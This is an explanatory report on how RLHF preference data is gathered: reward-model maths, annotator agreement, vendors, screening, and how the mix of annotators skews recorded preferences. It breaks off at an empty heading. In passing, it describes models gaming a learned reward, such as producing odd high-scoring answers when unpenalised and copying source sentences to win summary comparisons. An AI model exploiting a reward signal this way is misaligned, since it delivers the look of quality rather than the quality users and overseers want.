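# Recruiting, paying and informing the people who produce preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback

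## What preference data is and who produces it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, then marks the best one. Each judgement is a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is preference data. Anyone who makes comparisons is an annotator, whatever their contract. Annotators include lawyers paid a consultant's fee and crowdworkers, who take tasks through online platforms, usually as self-employed contractors.

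Laboratories buy these judgements because many requests have no correct answer to check against. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' replies to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One rhymes strictly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. No program can check which is better, but most readers will have an opinion within a minute, even if they could not have written either poem. The method works mainly because, as Lambert says in *Preference Data*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

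### One comparison, followed through training

In a smaller example from the same lecture, the prompt asks for the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator picks B.

Another annotator could reasonably pick A, which answers the question without adding a date that needs checking. Whether extra detail counts as a merit depends on the instructions. The training record usually keeps only the prompt, the two answers and which one the annotator preferred. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred.

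The comparison then goes into the training of a reward model. This is a second model, usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into a prediction about people:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

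Say the half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The formula then predicts that an annotator will choose B with a probability of 69%. The training procedure measures how far such predictions fall short with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. In words, it is the average, over all N comparisons, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator actually chose:

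loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The annotator chose B, so this comparison adds 0.37 to the sum; choosing A would have added 1.17. Training changes the reward model in small steps that lower the average, here by raising the scores of answers like B and lowering those of answers like A. A comparison's effect on the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the chosen answer, so the unexpected choice, A (0.69), would have had more than twice the effect of the expected one, B (0.31). An accidental click has the same effect as a deliberate choice of the same answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless choices by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are.

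Annotators often rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators saw between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Ranking answers together saves reading time, but the 36 pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model memorised its training data after a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together. A requester (the laboratory or research group that commissions the work) should therefore ask how many different prompts and annotators a reported number of comparisons comes from.

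In the last step the language model itself changes. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract a penalty from each score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and ρ the model it started from. The penalty grows as the model becomes more likely to produce answers that its starting version would seldom have written, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model would start producing strange answers that happen to score well, since the reward model was trained only on comparisons of ordinary ones.

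Annotators never see most of the text the model generates in this step. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, 5,000 human choices were enough to steer training on two million generated texts, or 400 texts per choice. Needing so few choices makes the method appealing, but it also means that a habit shared by a few dozen annotators can end up in everything the model writes. Tuning had a large effect in InstructGPT's case, where annotators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

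### How often careful people agree

The usual first check on preference data is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, give the same answer. A low rate does not necessarily mean that annotators were careless, because careful readers can have different preferences. If 80% of careful readers prefer the first goldfish poem, two of them drawn at random will both choose it with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both choose the second with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they will agree 68% of the time.

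If a requester took 68% agreement as a sign of sloppy work and dropped the people in the minority, agreement would rise, but the data would no longer show that one reader in five prefers the other poem. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this split with a modest gap between the two poems' scores. When many comparisons split 80 to 20, the loss is lowest if the scores differ by about 1.39.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Annotators would agree at about the first rate if they split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, or if they all agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. In the latter case, more than half of the budget pays for random answers. A requester needs several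 people's answers to the same pairs to tell the two cases apart, which is why Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five annotators each.

Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. With four answers, guessing gives 25% agreement. On such questions, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with their hired annotators only 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. The 60% is a rough ceiling set by the difficulty of the task. The shortfall below it must have another cause, such as a different understanding of the instructions or less care, so it is more useful to a requester than either figure alone.

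High agreement among annotators is by itself weak evidence that they are judging quality. If every annotator picked the longer answer, they would agree 100% of the time. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters may converge on surface cues only loosely connected with quality.

### The chain from laboratory to annotator

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to help train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They gave the contractors one or two sentences about each task and asked them to choose between pairs of video clips lasting a second or two. Each choice took three to five seconds, and no experiment used more than about five hours of human time. One hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2,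 a large pretrained language model, and bought the judgements from Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited a team of about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork.

Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and produced around 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's risk report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate fixed answers, so the 133 million exchanges include more than comparisons. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the people.

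A vendor is a company that recruits and manages annotators for a requester. Beneath it there is often a platform, the website on which tasks appear and through which payment flows. Some companies are both, and a university group may do without a vendor and post its tasks on a platform directly. Contracts vary, but the decisions usually fall out roughly like this:

| | Pay | Instructions | Admission |
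|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Sets the budget; can demand a minimum rate | Decides what "better" means | Can demand skills, languages or a test |
| Vendor | Sets the annotator's rate and keeps a margin | Agrees the text with the requester; trains people on it | Recruits, vets and removes people |
| Platform | Charges fees and releases payment | Displays the task and the answer form | Controls accounts and who sees which task |
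| Annotator | Accepts or declines | Interprets the text case by case | Applies, and can leave |

A requester can do more of this itself. Ouyang and colleagues selected the InstructGPT annotators with their own screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. A requester that doesn't deal with workers directly has to rely on its contract instead. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through "data work platforms" and that its procurement contracts set out its wellness standards for them. It also states that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but the card does not include a pay rate.

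Lambert describes buying preference data from the buyer's side. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those early batches. The buyer and vendor agree on the detailed instructions, which determine how long a comparison takes, only after they settle the contract. They can therefore fix a price before anyone has written the instructions, which is awkward for people paid per comparison.

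Comparisons help most when the answers come from a model closely related to the one in training. A laboratory that has moved on to a new model therefore needs new comparisons, and can't avoid the hurry by stockpiling them. Vendors also book their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert estimates that laboratories spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used in a final model.

### What human comparisons are still for

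Much of the feedback that trains a model in 2026 comes from automatic checks and rubrics rather than preference data. Laboratories use a program to check answers where one can. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) went through a long stage of reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards" on mathematics, code, office work and many other tasks. In software engineering, the model earns the reward only if its repair passes hidden tests. Where a program cannot check the answer but an expert can list what a good one contains, a grader (often another model) marks the answer against that list, or rubric. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) treats training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. The model was trained on five sets of tasks that experts had built for the vendor Surge AI, one set at a time, and the software set alone raised its score on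 a programming benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%.

This has changed what vendors sell. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions users' interactions, text from other models, and data that the company and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals who reproduced real office work. The summary gives no figure for comparisons.

In some projects, models now make most of the comparisons, which is called AI feedback. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on 26 million pairs, far more than their annotators could have read. People checked a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled further pairs using similar gold examples as a guide. The researchers also used the gold set to find the reward model's remaining errors and chose the next pairs accordingly. The final round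 of labelling, which was the largest, involved no people. Because each human choice serves as a standard for thousands of machine ones, an error in the gold set does more harm than an error in an ordinary collection.

NVIDIA moved away from that formula for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and used a generative reward model, a language model that predicts which answer is better and how helpful each one is. Training this model still requires correct rankings. Much of this data came from people, through HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by human annotators, and part of a set of 140,000 comparisons from Arena, a public website whose visitors compare chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same mixture for its RLHF stage. Annotators' choices can therefore influence models that their requester never had in mind.

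A study of legal work by Yang and colleagues supports using comparisons as well as rubrics. The researchers had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, and asked practising attorneys to judge the answers both ways. The ranking from comparisons closely matched the intended order (a mean rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect), while the rubric scores matched it only weakly (0.150). Comparisons also took less than half the time. The better version won only 66.9% of single comparisons, and the strong result came from pooling about 50 judgements per task. The study measured how well people recover differences created through prompting, using one set of rubrics, and the researchers did not train a model. Other researchers, cited by Yang and colleagues, have reported that training on rubrics improved instruction-following more than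 using reward models trained on preferences.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest leading models is unknown. Anthropic's September system card still lists "preference selection" first among its crowdworkers' tasks.

Whoever commissions preference data has to decide who will judge, how much to pay them and what to tell them before collecting the first comparison. All three decisions affect the reward model. Its scores follow the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT mostly reflected the preferences of their annotators and themselves, not "human values" in general. Pay affects how long annotators can spend on each comparison, and a choice made at a glance carries the same weight in the loss as one made after checking the facts. Instructions determine which faults count. Ziegler and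 colleagues, for example, told annotators to penalise inaccuracy in summaries but didn't mention copying, and ended up with models that mostly copied whole sentences.

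## Choosing a platform and screening annotators

A requester can recruit annotators itself or pay a company to find them, and this choice largely determines what it can check later. On an open marketplace, the requester sees each person's work but has to screen applicants itself. A vendor does the screening but may return only the finished comparisons. Either way, someone has to decide which applicants judge well enough to keep, and there is less evidence on how to do that than one might expect.

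### Five routes to annotators

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an open marketplace where requesters post small tasks with a price and crowdworkers pick the ones they want. Prolific is a research panel of people who have signed up for studies and filled in a profile. Scale AI and Surge AI are managed vendors that recruit annotators through their own sites, Outlier and DataAnnotation respectively. Mercor is an expert marketplace that matches specialists such as lawyers, doctors and engineers with contract work. A company with a popular chatbot can also ask its own users for their preferences.

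| Route | Who can join | What the requester sees and controls | Cost and speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | Almost anyone the platform approves | Sees each worker's answers and record; sets the price, filters and tests | Low fees; answers within hours | Rushed or random answers |
| Research panel | People who register and describe themselves | Chooses people by profile; sees each person's answers | Moderate fees; hours to days | Inaccurate profiles; people drop out of long projects |
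| Managed vendor | Applicants who pass the vendor's tests | Often sees only the delivered comparisons; relies on the contract | Higher prices; weeks to start, then large volumes | Poor screening that the requester can't see |
| Expert marketplace | People with credentials in a field | Sees CVs and interviews; can choose individuals | Highest prices; slow for rare specialities | Experts who know the field but judge inconsistently |
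| A product's own users | Anyone who uses the product | Sees prompts and choices; can't choose or train people | Almost free; continuous | Careless clicks |

Data-labeling companies change quickly. Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, which gave Meta's competitors a reason to ask who might learn from the prompts and instructions they sent to Scale. Surge AI now sells expert-built training tasks as well as preference comparisons. Before designing a project around a platform, a requester should confirm that it still accepts new projects, where its workers live and who else can see the data.

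Mechanical Turk's main attraction is speed. When Anthropic collected comparisons there and on Upwork at the same time, the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where a requester can easily pay by the hour. They also tried opening the task to Mechanical Turk's general and international workers. Spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, but the researchers did not study the difference systematically.

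A managed vendor screens annotators for the requester but hides most of the process. Ziegler and colleagues sent Scale AI prompts with four answers each and got back the number of the chosen answer. Scale tested the workers and discarded the work of those who failed, without showing its customers the details. The workers therefore did more work than the researchers received, and on a short project the testing and discarded work could easily exceed the work delivered. Two vendors' prices per comparison may not be comparable if one discards far more work.

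Experts need checking too. A requester that pays for annotators with credentials may still have to pool several judgements, as with the attorneys in the legal study.

### A product's own users

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. A hired annotator has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT's annotators could guess wrong.

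Users have no particular reason to choose carefully, though, and the company can't easily check them. It can't use the usual check, gold questions (tasks with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones), because the users decide what to ask.

Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, A and B, one of which is generally better. An attentive user will choose the better model more often, while someone clicking at random will split evenly:

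P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a user with η = 0.5 chooses A 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time.

It takes many comparisons to tell random clickers from attentive users. Suppose the company keeps everyone who has chosen A at least 60% of the time. After 25 comparisons, 21% of random clickers would pass and 10% of fully attentive users would fail. After 100 comparisons, these error rates fall to about 3% and 1%, but someone who rarely sees a pair of answers may take a very long time to reach 100.

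The company also has to know μ. A user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs. The weakest part of the method is that their main analysis assumes μ is the same for everyone. A user who likes short answers might pay full attention and still choose the "worse" model half the time, and the filter would discard this person as careless. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, which would reduce the problem. In their experiments, training on the filtered choices improved the resulting models.

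### Screening, step by step

A requester can test hired annotators before relying on them. Screening usually begins with eligibility filters and a screening test, a trial task that decides who gets in. Annotators then complete paid training and must meet an admission threshold. The requester can remove them at any stage.

The people running the project should do the task themselves first. Otherwise they can't tell whether an applicant who disagrees with them has misread the task or found a real ambiguity. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers made many of the comparisons themselves, hired a few annotators and talked through their disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group.

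Eligibility filters are conditions that a platform can check easily, such as country, language or past record. Bai and colleagues admitted Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held the platform's "Masters" qualification. The law can limit which filters are used. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a team for InstructGPT that could recognise offensive content about many groups, but they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The answers were self-assessments, so they were only a rough guide.

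That question was one of four parts of InstructGPT's screening. In the other three, candidates flagged sensitive content in prompts and answers, ranked several answers to the same prompts, and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 on the 1-to-7 scale they used to grade the writing. These were soft cut-offs, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results.

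A short screening test is an unreliable measure of how often a candidate agrees with the researchers. If passing requires 75% agreement on 20 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement rate is 65% has a 25% chance of passing, and one whose rate is 85% has a 7% chance of failing. With 100 comparisons, the weaker candidate's chance of passing drops to about 2%.

The choice of test items matters as much as their number. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so a test with a 75% cut-off on ordinary comparisons could fail some of the researchers. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so comparisons that the researchers have discussed and settled make a fairer test.

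A paid training round gives people a chance to learn before anyone rejects them. Stiennon and colleagues had new annotators work through the same set of summaries. For some comparisons, the annotators immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. A speed requirement keeps the cost down but can also exclude slow, careful readers, so a requester should decide separately whether it needs one.

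Screening continues after admission. Stiennon and colleagues took 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare annotators and discuss disagreements with them. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, sometimes made individual video calls, and fired the lowest performers. To check whether standards were drifting, they included comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. Annotators' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

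Scale used gold questions to screen freelancers for Ziegler and colleagues. A few trusted annotators learned the task first, and the items on which several of them agreed became gold questions for the wider workforce. Freelancers who did badly on these lost access. At first nobody could distinguish the gold questions from the real ones, because the same model had written both. As training changed the model's style, the real questions began to look different, so an alert freelancer could have worked out which ones were tests. The project also sent judgements straight into training, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor worker's choices by the time Scale identified that worker. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting judgements in batches would be better because it leaves time for checks.

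Gold questions work poorly for open conversation. In Anthropic's project, workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder. Removing workers with low scores would therefore have removed some of the most ambitious. The models also changed often, which made scores from different weeks hard to compare.

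### Results from 2019 to 2022

The early projects are part of the method's history, since their models were far weaker than those of 2026 and many of the faults were easier to spot. The projects used different numbers of options, but a rough way to compare their agreement rates is to calculate how far each rate is from guessing to full agreement. For an agreement rate a and a guessing rate g, this is (a − g) / (1 − g).

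| Project | Who agrees with whom | Guessing rate | Agreement rate | Distance from guessing to full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Researcher and annotator | 25% | 38% or 46% | 17% or 28% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Two researchers | 25% | 61% | 48% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | 50% | 73% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 50% | 73% | 46% |
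| Ouyang and colleagues, screened | Two annotators | 50% | 72.6% | 45% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened | Two annotators | 50% | 77.3% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | 50% | 63% | 26% |

The table gives two figures for Ziegler and colleagues because their main text and appendix disagree. The main text reports that researchers and annotators agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The appendix gives those figures as agreement between pairs of annotators, and puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 44% and 38%. In both versions, annotators agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with one another. Ziegler and colleagues had little direct contact with the annotators, and relied on written instructions and about 100 worked examples. They suspected that some annotators were mainly checking whether a summary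 copied the original text, which is quick to do.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries of the same kind of Reddit posts, and their annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This is the best early evidence for close contact with annotators, but the project also used larger models, asked for choices between two summaries rather than four, collected data in batches and recruited through Upwork and a second vendor as well as Scale. The researchers left out comparisons where either the annotator or the researcher was indifferent, which probably raised the agreement rate. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the training and the chat room alone.

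After this careful screening, Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the workers with poorer agreement, but this did not make the reward model more accurate. They also found that low-confidence comparisons were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to drop. These results are less surprising if errors are random, because a choice from someone who is right 65% of the time still carries about a sixth as much information as a choice from someone who is right 85% of the time. But if the workers with poorer agreement share a habit, such as rewarding copied sentences, more data from them would teach the reward model that habit more firmly.

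Asking several people the same question is an alternative to stricter screening. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common answer among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each pair had one correct answer and the annotators had made errors independently, agreement would have risen to about 81%, so some pairs probably had no clear winner. The researchers usually preferred to pay for one label on each of three different comparisons.

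In InstructGPT, unscreened annotators agreed with one another more often than screened ones did. The gap of 4.7 percentage points is too large to be likely by chance, so screening doesn't guarantee higher agreement among annotators. It can still be useful, because the test selected people who agreed with the researchers and noticed harmful content. Such people may agree with one another less often because they notice more faults and weigh them differently.

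The two groups may also have been doing different work. The unscreened annotators produced no training data, so their rate must come from evaluating finished models. Annotators were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in those evaluations, but helpfulness first when labeling training data. If the screened group's rate includes training comparisons, the two groups were judging different answers by different rules. A fair trial would randomly assign applicants to screening or no screening, give everyone the same pairs and compare the resulting reward models. The InstructGPT paper did find that both groups preferred the tuned models to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so screening hardly mattered for detecting a difference that large.

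Anthropic screened more loosely in 2022. Bai and colleagues identified the most productive Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, then read their conversations and kept those who wrote with sophistication and variety. They assumed that people who write well also judge well, but never tested this directly, and the workers' agreement with the researchers, measured afterwards, was only about 63%. The training still worked, and the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. A model that learns from many people's choices can average out some of their individual errors.

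This process, with a similar check on Upwork, produced a pool of about 30 "select" workers, around half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk workers usually made 80–85% of the pool's comparisons each week, because they took on more tasks and payment per task encouraged shorter conversations. On average, each of them made four to six times as many comparisons as an Upwork worker. Even if the workers within each half had contributed equally, the pool would have been only about as broad as one of 21 equally active people (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). A requester that wants a broad pool has to limit how much each person can contribute, or at least check how much each person did.

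### Community Alignment, 2025

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had to screen thousands of annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They wanted comparisons from people with different values, so they could not reject everyone who disagreed with them. They recruited through a data-labelling platform in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in two waves in the spring and autumn of 2025. The final dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The median annotator held 26 conversations and the busiest held 249.

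The vendor checked language first. Outside India, annotators had to be native speakers of their country's main language. In India, each person worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. Everyone also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's managers needed to read the annotators' explanations.

Each person then completed ten training tasks with the same structure as the real ones, and could ask questions during them. Some tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. For example, one prompt requested an essay for a school science project, and the answers were an essay, a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Such a test can identify people who don't read the answers without penalising unusual tastes, but it can't identify people who read carefully and judge badly.

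Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, or about one per person. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. If the tests fell at random among each person's ten tasks, more than a third of annotators would have seen none during training. Only about a quarter would have seen at least two, so the rule could not have removed most careless annotators at this stage.

The project also required each "queue" of 500 annotators from one country and language to pass at least 85% of its attention tests before starting the main work. Someone who clicks at random will pass a quarter of the tests on average, so a queue could contain 100 random clickers and still qualify if everyone else passed every time. The requirement helps catch badly run queues, but individual checks are still needed to find careless annotators in the queues that pass.

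For those checks, annotators wrote down why they had preferred an answer. They did this at every turn during training and for 28% of their choices in the main phase. During training, Meta's auditors and the vendor's managers graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as low, medium or high quality. A queue could continue only if at least 85% of the grades were medium or high. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI tools to write. Over the whole project they removed more than 350 people, about a tenth the size of the final pool. Explanations take a lot of time to read, but they give an auditor something to judge when there is no correct answer. They don't prove that the person chose for the stated reason, and a careful cheat could use AI to write convincing ones.

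### Why the quotas failed

Zhang and colleagues also gave the vendor demographic targets. In each country, the annotators were supposed to match generative AI users in age, gender and education, and the national population in ethnicity where no figures for users existed. The vendor could usually invite people in the right proportions, but too few of those invited from some groups did the work. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. A contract should therefore set quotas on completed comparisons, because quotas on invitations do little to ensure the right mix of annotators.

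The researchers missed these targets for different reasons. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call, and many of their tasks arrived late or incomplete. France, Italy and India had little or no official data on ethnicity, so the researchers used substitutes such as language or immigration status. Education was the hardest target to meet, because people who do this kind of work are more educated than average and the English requirement probably narrowed the pool further. In the United States, 77% of the annotators had completed a degree or other post-secondary course, and only 8% had stopped at secondary school or earlier.

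The second wave of recruitment aimed at the groups missing from the first. The researchers then used an algorithm to pick a balanced subset in each country, 2,215 people in total. Age, gender and ethnicity came within five percentage points of the targets, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, who came within ten. The researchers gave up on balancing education and warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

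Balancing the sample after the data is collected can only remove people. The Indian subset keeps nearly all of the women, about 350, but only around half of the men. Across the five countries, 39% of the annotators fall outside the balanced subsets, so anyone who needs balanced data has to leave out their work, which Meta paid for.

The same researchers had more success with a survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that matched the national population in age, gender, education and region. Each participant chose among four ready-made answers to 20 prompts, in a local language. This was much less work than holding several conversations with a model and explaining choices in English, which suggests that the demands of the task kept people from taking part in Community Alignment. Because the tasks differed so much, the two projects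 don't show that a panel always recruits better than a vendor. A requester that cares more about a balanced sample than about long conversations can ask many people for a few judgements each, in their own language and with software that a 60-year-old has tested.

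## How the choice of annotators changes the recorded preferences

A reward model could score the same answers differently if it were trained on different people's comparisons. People may choose differently because of their values and culture, their language and education, or their expertise. The division of work also affects the recorded preferences, since a few very active annotators can outweigh everyone else. These causes are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. For example, recruiting in more countries doesn't help with a medical question if none of the annotators understand it.

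### A pool split 70 to 30

Suppose annotators compare equally accurate answers in two styles, brisk and warm, and choose the brisk one 70% of the time. The reward model can represent this split by scoring the brisk answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the warm one.

The trouble starts when the language model trains on these scores. With the penalty described earlier, which β controls, the highest average reward goes to a model that writes each answer with this probability:

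π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model used both styles equally often, the odds of a brisk answer to a warm one after tuning would be exp(0.85/β). At β = 1 the tuned model would match the pool, with 70% brisk answers. At β = 0.1 it would write about 4,800 brisk answers for every warm one. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, at which the warm style would almost disappear. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

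A pool of annotators could choose brisk answers over warm ones 70% of the time in two ways. Each annotator might pick the brisk answer seven times in ten, or 70% of annotators might always want brisk answers while the other 30% always want warm ones. A reward model trained without annotator identities can't distinguish these cases, yet in the second, three people in ten end up with a style they would always reject. To find out which pool it has, a requester needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them.

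Majority voting exaggerates the split. If three people drawn at random judge each pair and the requester keeps only the most common answer, the brisk style wins 78% of the time and the score gap grows to 1.29. The requester could not tell from the data if most of the eventual users would have preferred warm answers.

### Values and culture

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, born in 75 countries, and had them talk to 21 language models. Each participant described their background and values, then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider and continued the conversation with their favourite. The researchers told the models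 to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the ratings. The conversations were in English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b dropped seven in Asia and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. The ranking also depended on the subject. For example, zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics but not in open conversation, and claude-2 did the reverse. Some differences remained even when people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

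The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative American and British samples, let each group choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American data, a group of 100 men chose less well for the whole population than a representative group of 100. A group of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population on average than the representative group, but worse for people who weren't white.

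The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four, compared with 25% if participants had chosen at random. PRISM compared finished models from 2023, so it doesn't measure how much reward models trained on these groups' preferences would differ.

Zhang and colleagues looked at values more directly in their YouGov survey of 3,000 people in each of five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. Most of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). Participants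 saw an answer from each end, a balanced one and a default answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers left out choices of the default answer, scored each remaining choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, and averaged each person's scores.

The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models came out secular-rational and self-expressive. Their scores matched the preferences of only 41% of people, counting everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. This is a looser test than whether any model suits a person, because it only checks whether the person is on the models' side of the chart.

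Some of the spread among people is due to chance. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if split evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three scored answers would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of at least 0.15. Each model's score covered all the prompts, so chance affected it less. But chance can't explain why the models lean the same way.

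Preferences in the survey varied mainly within countries. The five national distributions looked much alike, and each included people in every part of the chart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the survey used ordinary prompts, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. For everyday requests, adding a country to the pool may therefore add less variety than recruiting different kinds of people in the countries already included.

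*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found, across 23,000 judgements, that the demographic groups it recorded were about equally likely to favour actions that showed a given trait. Ten people judged each scenario by choosing the better of two actions. The researchers still recommended a larger sample with more cultures and regions. Equal averages can also hide disagreement within groups, because two groups may each split 50/50 on every scenario.

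### Why a varied pool needs varied answers

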